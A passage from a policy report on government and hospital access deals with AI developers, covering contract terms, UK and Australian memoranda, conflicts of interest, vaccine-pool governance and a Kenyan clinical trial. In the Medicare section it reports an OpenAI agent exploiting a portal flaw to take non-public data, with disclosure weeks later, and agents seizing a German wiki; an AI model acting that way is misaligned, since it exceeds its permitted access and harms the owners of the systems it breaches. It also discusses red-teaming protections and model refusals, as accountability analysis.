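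The appeals court gave weight to this worry. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), described the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin's findings address part of this concern, since Anthropic had no way to shut the model off. But a model can still refuse a request because of its training, and testing beforehand may not reveal every refusal.

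Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, "lawful" is a weak limit, because the legislature has not yet considered those uses. Amodei accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

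Much of the disagreement disappears if the buyer can use another supplier. Lin held that the department was free to choose its supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. If a company refuses in that situation, the government gets a somewhat worse model and the company loses a contract. The disagreement is much harder to resolve when only one developer has the necessary model, because either the company restricts an elected government or the government forces the company to supply its model for a use it thinks dangerous. Congress could settle that by authorising or prohibiting particular uses. The courts have so far decided only whether the sanctions were legal.

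A housing charity cannot threaten sanctions, so it can only negotiate or leave. It should insist that the developer state its limits before signing and add no new ones during the term, except where the law requires them.

### What GSA wrote into its own terms

On 6 March, a week after Trump's order, GSA published a draft clause for its AI contracts. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and would override the supplier's own terms. The draft also prohibited systems from refusing to answer because of a supplier's discretionary policies. If the clause had taken effect, a civilian agency could have claimed much the same freedom that the Department of Defense wanted.

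After suppliers objected, GSA dropped both provisions in a revision of 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares this revision with the March draft. Under the June version, the government could use the system only for the purposes in the contract, and only with commercially available features.

The June revision was stricter than the March version in one respect. It required suppliers to ensure that their systems were truthful and free of "ideological dogma", rather than just make commercial efforts to keep them so. GSA could run unannounced tests for bias without disclosing its questions in advance.

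Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the final clause on 1 October as a deviation from its normal purchasing rules, which let it act before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

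The June wording is a better model for a hospital than "any lawful use". A hospital can list what it does with patient records, and the list protects patients if a manager later wants to use the system for something else.

### Monitoring of use

A developer that watches for misuse may see confidential requests. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that only records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

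The twelve-hospital network could propose a compromise in which alerts go first to a trained person at the hospital. They should go there first because a doctor treating an overdose may ask questions that trigger a filter. The contract could then require the hospital to report serious misuse to the developer without handing over the patient's record. In return, the developer would want evidence that somebody reads the alerts.

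### Data retention and training

GSA's June version treated prompts, source files, answers and metadata as government data. Suppliers could not use this data to train or improve their models, or to guide marketing and sales. They had to restrict which of their staff could see it, keep it apart from other customers' data, and delete it securely at the end of the contract. They also had to report any security incident within 72 hours and then provide daily updates.

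OpenAI tells participants in its free programme for academics that it does not use their data for training "by default". Somebody can change a default, so a health service should ask for a prohibition on training with its data that no user or administrator can switch off.

A provider may store data even if it does not train on it. OpenAI has normally stored API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A court can extend such a period. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not cover API customers whose agreements provided for no retention. For patient records, no retention is the safest term to seek, with the hospital keeping its own logs.

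The June version also had two gaps that other buyers should not copy. It excluded models inside common products such as word processors, so a benefit claim that an official pasted into a writing assistant might not be protected. And Pullin and colleagues point out that it made contractors responsible for AI companies that might have no direct contract with the government and might not even know they were supporting a government contract. A hospital that buys through a reseller has the same problem, so it needs both the developer and the reseller to accept the data terms in writing.

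### Changes, retirement and service levels

Under the June version, a supplier had to give at least 30 days' notice before a planned material change, such as replacing one model with another. If the supplier found that a change might increase bias, make answers less truthful or raise safety concerns, it generally had seven days to report this.

Thirty days' notice is enough for the hospital network to test a replacement model, if it prepares. If the new model summarized 1,000 old records and doctors spent five minutes checking each summary, the checks would take about 83 hours, or seven hours at each hospital. But notice alone does not keep the old model available if the new one fails the test. The contract should keep both models available for a month or two and let the network leave without penalty if the replacement is worse.

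Retirement is a bigger problem for research. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so a retirement could cut short a two-year study. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Researchers could then repeat an experiment later, but only if Anthropic agrees to run the old model again. A research agreement should name the model version and guarantee access to it until the study ends.

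Service levels set how much of the time the system must work. A promise of 99 per cent availability permits 7.2 hours of failure in a 30-day month. If the network's 5,000 daily summaries arrive evenly around the clock, that much downtime would delay about 1,500 summaries a month. At 99.9 per cent, the limit is 43 minutes a month.

The usual remedy for missing a service target is a credit against the bill, which is worthless to users who pay nothing. Users with donated access should instead ask for the same priority as paying customers when the developer runs short of computing power.

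### Suspension, liability and exit

Federal agencies may have little time to change supplier, as some learned in February. On the day of Trump's order, GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its shared platform. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and by the following Monday it was telling staff to identify where they depended on it and look for alternatives. The agency responsible for American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that involved Claude. The Department of Defense had allowed itself up to six months for the same change.

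A contract should give a civilian body a similar transition, so far as the law permits. It should also limit the developer's own power to suspend access. If one hospital employee breaks the rules, the developer should close that person's account, give a reason and allow an appeal, while the rest of the network keeps its access.

Liability clauses need particular care when access is free or nearly free, because liability limits are often tied to price. GSA's June version could make a supplier pay the reasonable cost of shutting down a system that had breached its rules on bias, up to a percentage of the contract's value. If the limit were 20 per cent, the agency could recover up to $120,000 on a $600,000 contract, but only 20 cents on a $1 contract. Commercial software terms often limit liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous year, which are almost nothing for donated access.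 A public body should ask for a liability limit of at least a fixed sum, whatever the contract's price. A developer may reasonably refuse to accept unlimited liability for a gift, but it can insure against a fixed amount.

When the contract ends, deletion protects patients only if the hospital already has a copy of what it needs: its instructions to the model, its logs, the 2,000 doctors' summaries it supplied for fine-tuning, and its test results. GSA's June version gave the government ownership of custom work as soon as the contractor created it, though the developer would probably still keep a fine-tuned model. The summaries and tests are the valuable part because another supplier can use them.

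### What researchers may test and publish

OpenAI limits its free academic programme to research-intensive universities. This excludes journalists, charities and independent testers, some of whom examine AI companies closely. If a university already has an institutional subscription, the free access is provided through the university's workspace.

The programme is mainly for research that uses a model, such as protein analysis or reviewing literature. OpenAI's announcement does not give researchers a right to publish without approval or protect them from losing their accounts over critical findings. OpenAI also published no terms on either point when it launched its consortium of 15 institutions. Participants may have such protections in private agreements, but an applicant should ask for them in writing.

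OpenAI has been more explicit about research on its models through the API. In its *Sharing & Publication Policy*, it welcomes papers about the API's weaknesses and invites, but does not require, researchers to notify it. A separate access programme has offered up to $1,000 in credits for research on subjects such as fairness, misuse and alignment (making models behave as their makers and users intend). The ordinary usage rules still apply. OpenAI's terms also prohibit customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models, which could stop a university from training an open model on those answers.

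Evaluators with deeper access tend to have less freedom to publish. An API user can write up any answer the model gives, but METR had to accept redactions when it worked inside Anthropic. An embedded evaluator should at least insist on being allowed to disclose that redactions were made, as METR was.

A critical researcher can also lose access altogether. Marcus and Southen (2024) showed in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen, an artist, while he was investigating. The company had an interest in stopping the work, and he had no independent body to appeal to.

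### The proposed safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who test AI systems. Red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often requires requests that the usage policy prohibits. For example, a tester has to ask a model to help with fraud to find out whether it will.

The first protection is a legal promise by the developer not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The second is technical and would keep developers from suspending those researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another trusted body could vet researchers, so that the developer would not choose which researchers qualify. Alternatively, a developer could give reasons for each suspension and offer a proper appeal. More than 350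 people signed an open letter in support.

Suppose a university team plans to ask a model 1,000 questions to test whether it gives dangerous advice about medicines. After 400 questions, an automatic filter flags the pattern and closes the team's account. A promise not to sue doesn't help the team, because nobody has threatened to sue it. If the university had registered the study and its accounts, the developer could have checked the register before closing the account.

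Developers reasonably object that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues' legal protection addresses much of this concern because it depends on conduct, so anyone who uses a flaw to steal data loses the protection, whatever their job. The technical protection, which shields researchers from account suspension, is riskier because suspensions are meant to stop harm before it happens. Vetting researchers reduces the risk, but it brings back the problem of excluding people without an institution behind them.

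Developers have adopted parts of the idea. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security testing to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for their findings or for publishing them, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting users' data and the developer's timetable for disclosing flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only its safety chapter, which contains this promise, and Meta refused to sign.

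The code protects evaluators who assess the serious, large-scale risks it covers, so it may not protect a charity testing whether a chatbot gives tenants bad legal advice. American law offers little more protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against a copyright exemption for research into bias in AI models, partly because the obstacles came more from the companies' control of their platforms than from copyright law. A university is therefore safest with a written promise from the developer not to sue over its research or suspend its accounts.

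### Clauses a public body should seek

Small bodies will rarely get all of these terms on their own, so they have good reason to negotiate through a health ministry or a group of universities.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tasks, fixed for the term, with safeguards adjusted to allow them | The model refuses legitimate work, or the developer adds a new restriction |
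| Misuse alerts go first to the public body | The developer's staff read confidential records |
| No training on the body's data, and no storage of sensitive requests | Private details reach a later model, or a court order preserves them |
| Notice of changes, with the old and new models running side by side | An untested model takes over the work |
| Access to a named version until a study ends | Researchers lose their model halfway through |
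| The same priority as paying customers | Donated users lose service at busy times |
| Suspension of single accounts, with reasons and an appeal | One person's mistake cuts off a whole hospital network |
| A minimum liability in money | A limit tied to a nominal price leaves nothing to recover |
| A transition period, and export of data before deletion | The body has days to find a replacement and must rebuild its work |
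| A right to publish without approval, and a safe harbour for testing | The developer blocks a critical paper or closes its author's account |

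## Who answers to the public

Contract terms protect the public body that signs the contract, but the people who use its services are not parties to it. If a model gives one of them bad advice, that person needs an official who has to respond, and the official needs some way to get an answer from the developer.

### From the citizen to the developer

The British government has chosen Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, its main website. According to Anthropic, the assistant will begin with employment, helping people find work, training and support.

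Suppose the GOV.UK assistant wrongly tells a jobseeker that taking a course won't affect her benefits, and she loses £400. She can complain to the benefits office, which can restore the money. But the office can't tell why the assistant made the mistake, or whether many other people got the same advice. It has to ask the team that runs GOV.UK, which has to ask Anthropic.

| Who is responsible | Whom they answer to | What the jobseeker can get from them | Where the chain can break |
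|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits office | Ministers, tribunals and Parliament | Her money and an apology | It did not choose the model and cannot examine it |
| The officials who run the partnership | Ministers and Parliament | Perhaps a reply through her MP | The agreement may have no targets to judge them by |
| The developer | Its board, its shareholders and any regulator with power over it | Probably nothing, since she has no contract with it | Beyond its legal duties, it decides what to disclose |

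A free service weakens the chain further, because a department that pays nothing has no payment to withhold.

### What Britain's memoranda promise

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation, usually not legally binding. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed one with each of three frontier developers. It has also signed AI memoranda with the chip designer Nvidia and the Canadian AI company Cohere.

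| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore better online access to government information | Look for uses across government, perhaps including justice, defence and education | Explore a Gemini offer for departments; try to develop a version based on England's curriculum |
| Science and infrastructure | Explore scientific uses and a secure supply chain | Perhaps explore data centres and research facilities | Priority access to AI science tools; help to launch automated laboratories |
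| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Continue joint research | Perhaps a new programme for sharing technical information | Priority technical access to frontier models |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The first agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mainly a list of subjects to explore. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even vaguer, with five sentences about what the parties "may" include or explore. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific. It names four tools that British scientists will get early access to, including AlphaGenome, for studying DNA, and WeatherNext, for forecasting the weather. It also rules out any exchange of personal data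 without a separate agreement.

The government published all three memoranda in full, but none contains a price, a number of users or a delivery date. "Priority access" is also hard to check, because the text doesn't specify how early British scientists will get the tools or who will have to wait.

City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reported criticism from academics and others of the OpenAI memorandum, which is not legally enforceable. Ministers can sign a non-binding text without committing public money, and they remain free to deal with anyone else. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* points out that the government could still accept an offer of Claude. But if a promised tool never arrives, neither the government nor a laboratory that was expecting it has a remedy under the memorandum.

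### What ministers told Parliament

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the OpenAI agreement "very thin on detail" and wanted guarantees about data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*.

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, referred the MP to the published texts. He also gave examples of work in progress, including the GOV.UK assistant and a project between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice, but no targets for either (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

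His best example was AISI, which had found dozens of weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic then addressed before releasing their models. This benefits the public, but it is hard to credit to the memoranda because both companies were already working with AISI when they signed.

Another MP asked how many of the department's AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in Britain. Narayan did not give a number, but replied that all five companies had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Google DeepMind is based in London, but the legal party to its memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

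Ministers have been more open about slow progress. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that many of the Google DeepMind commitments, including those on datasets, were still in their early phases (Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026)). That progress was reasonable eleven weeks after the signing, but without delivery dates Parliament can't tell when the work is overdue.

In December, Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). That may be true of most models, but he did not mention that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest one to AISI in September (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). An MP who read only his answer would not know that AISI's testing had any gaps.

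Parliament has even less power over a developer than over a minister. In November Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report because it could help other developers. White (2026) accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee was trying to understand how quickly AI was speeding up AI research, and it had to rely on the company's decision about what to remove.

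### How a gift can avoid a tender

Competitive tenders make officials compare suppliers and give reasons for their choice. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 generally requires a competitive tender for central government contracts above roughly £135,000. For most contracts above £5 million, the Act as passed also requires departments to publish the contract and set performance measures.

These rules apply to contracts in which the supplier gets something of monetary value in return. If a developer gives a department 10,000 free accounts for a year, the department may not have to hold a tender, publish a contract or set performance measures. Lawyers could argue that data or publicity counts as payment, but somebody would first have to learn about the gift and challenge it.

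A gift can also help the developer win the later contract. All three memoranda contain a clause to prevent unfair treatment in procurement, which stops officials from favouring a company because it is a partner, but the partner still has what it learned from working with those officials. Anthropic described the GOV.UK project as building on its memorandum, and said it had been working with DSIT since signing on how to bring AI into government services. A rival would have to compete without having had those conversations. The department could make a tender fairer by giving every bidder the results of earlier pilots and the questions used to test them.

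Suppliers can also make officials familiar with their products through training. In July 2025 Google Cloud agreed to train civil servants for free, according to Tech Policy Press, which criticised Britain's growing reliance on American companies. Narayan responded to this concern with a new purchasing strategy meant to help British start-ups and smaller firms win government work.

The government was using OpenAI's technology before the company signed its memorandum. DSIT used GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations, while officials still made the important decisions. The tool saves weeks of work. But if the government used it for a consultation on AI regulation, OpenAI's model would be sorting opinions about how to regulate OpenAI. The department should use another company's model for such a consultation, or have people check a sample.

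### One company in several roles

Anthropic partners with the British government, supplies it and develops models that AISI tests. In 2025 the department that signed the memoranda also housed AISI, so the same minister was responsible for attracting AI companies and for examining their products.

Engadget suggested that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools might be more inclined to favour the company. There is no public evidence that AISI has been lenient with a partner, and the dozens of weaknesses it reported suggest otherwise. But AISI relies on developers to submit their models voluntarily, so it has a reason to avoid angering them, even if this never affects its work.

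Individuals can have conflicting roles too. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They decided in August that he could hold both positions if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company.

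The public learned of the job on 2 September. Two days later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah described it as a global lobbying role that created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September but agreed to stay for two more months while the government looked for a successor.

McDonald (2026), the science minister, then published stricter terms for those two months. Under these terms, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts. His letter described the August assessment but did not include it, though Onwurah had asked to see the assessments, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic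 job*. Officials had accepted the arrangement in private, and it ended four days after it became public.

Universities face similar conflicts. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to Claude and other models while he was its AI adviser. Less than three weeks after the dean announced that Stubbs was stepping down from that role, he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remained on the faculty's committee on generative AI. Harvard should keep him out of any decision about renewing its access to Claude, even though the timing does not show that his advice was biased and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

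### Australia's agreement with Anthropic

The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April. Like the British ones, it covers technical exchanges on safety, help for researchers and ideas for using AI in the public service. It has no legal effect. Its clause ruling out preferential treatment for Anthropic is broader than the British equivalents, because it covers grants and regulatory decisions as well as procurement.

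The Australian Government also wanted Anthropic to invest in the country. That was the first aim listed in *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing for the ministers who met him that morning. The aim is not improper, but a government that hopes for a company's data centres may hesitate to regulate it strictly. The public can read the briefing because of Australia's freedom of information law, which may do more for accountability than the memorandum does.

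Australia at least has investment opportunities and research institutions to bargain with. Rwanda, which has its own agreement with Anthropic, has a much smaller market. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" can turn into dependence when the recipient has little power to set terms. They suggest that a large country such as India might use its market size to demand better terms, including the means to build AI locally. Poorer countries could perhaps do the same by negotiating together.

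Australia's memorandum does not require Anthropic to tell the government when one of its systems causes harm. An incident involving another developer soon showed why such a duty is needed.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and not as part of an access partnership. The case still shows how long a public body can wait to hear about a developer's mistake.

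The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, then found a flaw in a Medicare statistics portal and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
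|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 97 |

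According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July, but the emails and messages place it a month earlier. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. The deputy prime minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it.

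OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs, which may explain much of the first delay. The 29 days between the internal record and an email to a public inbox are harder to excuse. The Australian government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from that inbox to the prime minister's office.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's own procedures were built for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

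As in the Medicare case, disclosure came late when a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026).

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It planned a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The government did not release the full review at that point, apparently for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The emails and messages came out later that month because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them.

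If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within 72 hours of recording it, it would have told Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The requirement would not have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on OpenAI noticing what its agent had done. A clause in an access contract would not have helped, since it would normally cover only the service supplied under that contract. A government needs a law to cover agents it has not contracted for.

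### Who governs Gavi and the Global Fund

Gavi and the Global Fund, whose buying methods inspired the Frontier AI Collaborative, have boards on which recipients can vote, while the national memoranda have none.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Gavi's board had 27 voting members. Donor governments and recipient governments held five seats each. The World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation had one each. Vaccine manufacturers had two seats, one for companies in rich countries and one for those in developing countries. Civil society and research institutes had one each. The other nine members were independent individuals. Members had to declare their interests and withdraw from decisions in which they had a stake.

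Manufacturers can tell the board what they can realistically produce, but they also help govern an organisation that buys from their industry. Their two votes out of 27 can't carry a decision. Influence over the agenda is harder to measure, and the clearest evidence of it concerns a donor. Katerini Storeng, who interviewed people in and around Gavi for a study published in 2014, found that the Gates Foundation had helped to steer it towards measurable vaccine results and away from broader support for health systems. Donors can also leave without the board's consent. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop contributing.

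The Global Fund gives recipients more power. Its board has had two groups with ten votes each. One consists of donor governments, private foundations and companies, and the other of recipient governments, charities and communities affected by the diseases. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes in each group. With everyone present, four recipients can block a proposal that all ten donors support. Under a simple majority of the whole board, the donors would need only one recipient to vote with them.

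The Global Fund also has an inspector general who reports to the board, not to management, and publishes audits. In 2011 press coverage of fraud that the auditors had found led Germany and other donors to suspend payments. The fund tightened its financial controls, and its executive director left the following year. The board then dismissed the inspector general, citing unsatisfactory performance. The fund lost money and goodwill by publishing the findings, at least for a time, which helps to explain why few organisations volunteer to publish theirs. But donors and patients learned where money had gone missing. No memorandum in Britain or Australia provides for similar oversight.

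### What went wrong with COVAX

COVAX was the international pool for buying and sharing Covid-19 vaccines, led by Gavi, WHO and CEPI, a foundation that finances vaccine development. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

Much of the cause was outside COVAX's control. Rich countries had already bought most of the early vaccine supply directly from manufacturers. COVAX then relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped most exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own outbreak. An AI partnership that depends on one country's developers has the same weakness, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered.

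Other problems came from COVAX's own rules. Countries that paid for their own doses could claim them alongside countries that relied on donations. In June 2021, according to the Associated Press, COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, which had plenty of vaccine, and less than half as many to all of Africa. This followed the rules, which were meant to attract rich members rather than to measure need.

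Responsibility was also hard to trace. A health minister whose doses were late might have to deal with Gavi over the contract, WHO over the allocation and UNICEF over the delivery. COVAX kept its contracts with manufacturers confidential, so outsiders could not check what the companies had promised to deliver or when. The *New York Times* later reported that manufacturers had kept about $1.4 billion in advance payments for doses that COVAX cancelled once demand fell. Some of that was a fair price for reserving factory space in an emergency, but the public could not judge how much.

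COVAX supplied nearly two billion vaccine doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi credits it with preventing millions of deaths. Its record suggests that recipients need to see the contracts as well as sit on the board, and that the organisation needs supplies that its richest members can't buy up first.

### Which remedies would help

Publishing agreements by default would cost little and make the other remedies easier. A government could keep a public register of every AI partnership, with the agreement, its value, the official responsible, the promised results and their delivery dates. It should value gifts at list price so that they could count towards the threshold for a tender, as purchases do. At OpenAI's price of $15 per account per month, 10,000 free accounts would be worth $1.8 million a year before usage charges.

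If an agreement has to leave out a sensitive detail, someone other than the developer should approve the omission and set a date for reviewing it. Some companies may offer less if they have to publish the terms, but Gavi published the terms of its pneumococcal vaccine contracts and still found suppliers.

Giving recipients votes suits an organisation that buys for many countries or public bodies. The Global Fund's two groups are a good model for a Collaborative, though they would slow decisions. Developers should advise the board but not vote on contracts, because they would be selling to it. Within one country, a smaller step would be to give hospitals, unions and patients' groups a formal right to object before a health ministry renews a partnership. Neither arrangement can force a developer to supply a model, so recipients would have more control over the terms than over whether they get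 one.

The largest gap in the national memoranda is the lack of independent audit. Under its agreement, Google DeepMind supports research into how AI affects teaching and learning while also trying to develop a version of Gemini for English schools. The education department should pay someone else to find out whether the product helps children, however good the company's research may be. An auditor could also check 1,000 of the GOV.UK assistant's answers about benefits each month and publish the error rate. If a developer withholds some of the evidence from publication, the auditor should at least have the right to say whether the findings depend on it, as METR did at Anthropic.

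The hardest change is to separate regulators from partnership staff. The officials who test a model should not report to the person who negotiates investment from its developer, and a developer's employees on loan to a ministry should take no part in decisions about their employer. The Australian review proposed stricter reporting and also recommended exploring staff exchanges with frontier companies. Exchanges would give the government knowledge it badly needs, but could also create more cases like Clifford's.

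A waiting period between jobs would reduce that risk, but it would also discourage some of the few people who understand frontier models from working for the state. A reasonable compromise is to require a short waiting period for senior officials who handle contracts or regulation, and to publish any job offer as soon as they accept it. In Clifford's case, the public would have learned of the job a month earlier.

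## Whether access produces public benefit

Even a well-run partnership whose developer keeps its promises is a poor use of public money if the model doesn't make anyone healthier, better educated or better served. Ho and colleagues raised this doubt about their own proposal in 2023, warning that access was not the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. Researchers who have since tested AI in clinics and classrooms found better medical notes and, in one trial, better test scores, but no clear improvement in patients' health.

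### What an institution needs besides the model

Absorptive capacity is the staff, skills, data and infrastructure an institution needs to use a technology. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had to build much of this capacity before it could use a frontier model well. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

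AI Consult needs an internet connection, because Penda keeps its records in the cloud and the model runs on OpenAI's computers. It also needs electronic records, so it could not be used in a clinic that keeps its notes on paper. Penda moved to electronic records in 2017.

Staff time was harder to manage. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version of Penda's tool that gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically, but in early tests it produced too many red warnings about missing details, so Penda had to make it more lenient. Clinicians are also reluctant to take back a treatment they have already explained to a patient, so Penda valued a quick answer more than the extra ability of models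 that reason for longer.

Public benefit also depends on language and local knowledge. Most medical text used in training comes from rich countries, so Penda added Kenyan treatment guidelines to the model's instructions. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends public support for training data in local languages. It also notes that people may be unable to use an openly licensed model if they lack the data, computers and expertise to run it.

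Finally, these partnerships need people who know how to buy the technology. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any general-purpose model, so Penda can change suppliers without rebuilding the tool. Stinckwich and colleagues want funders to base renewals on regular reports of results, which requires staff who can distinguish good results from high usage.

### Better notes in Kenya, but no clear gain for patients

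Penda and OpenAI first studied AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, by comparing clinicians with and without it in 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI.

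Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a more independent trial, between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave credits and technical advice to Penda for developing the tool, but had no role in the study.

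The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. But the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

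The trial did not rule out a benefit either. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Penda's care was also better than average before the trial, which left less room for improvement, and the results may not apply to rural or public clinics.

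Clinicians' notes improved when they had AI. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. But the panel found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

Rare but important benefits may not show up in an average. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. That matters a great deal to the family, but one case can't show how often the tool helps in this way or how often it misleads someone.

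### Why the judges disagreed in Nigeria

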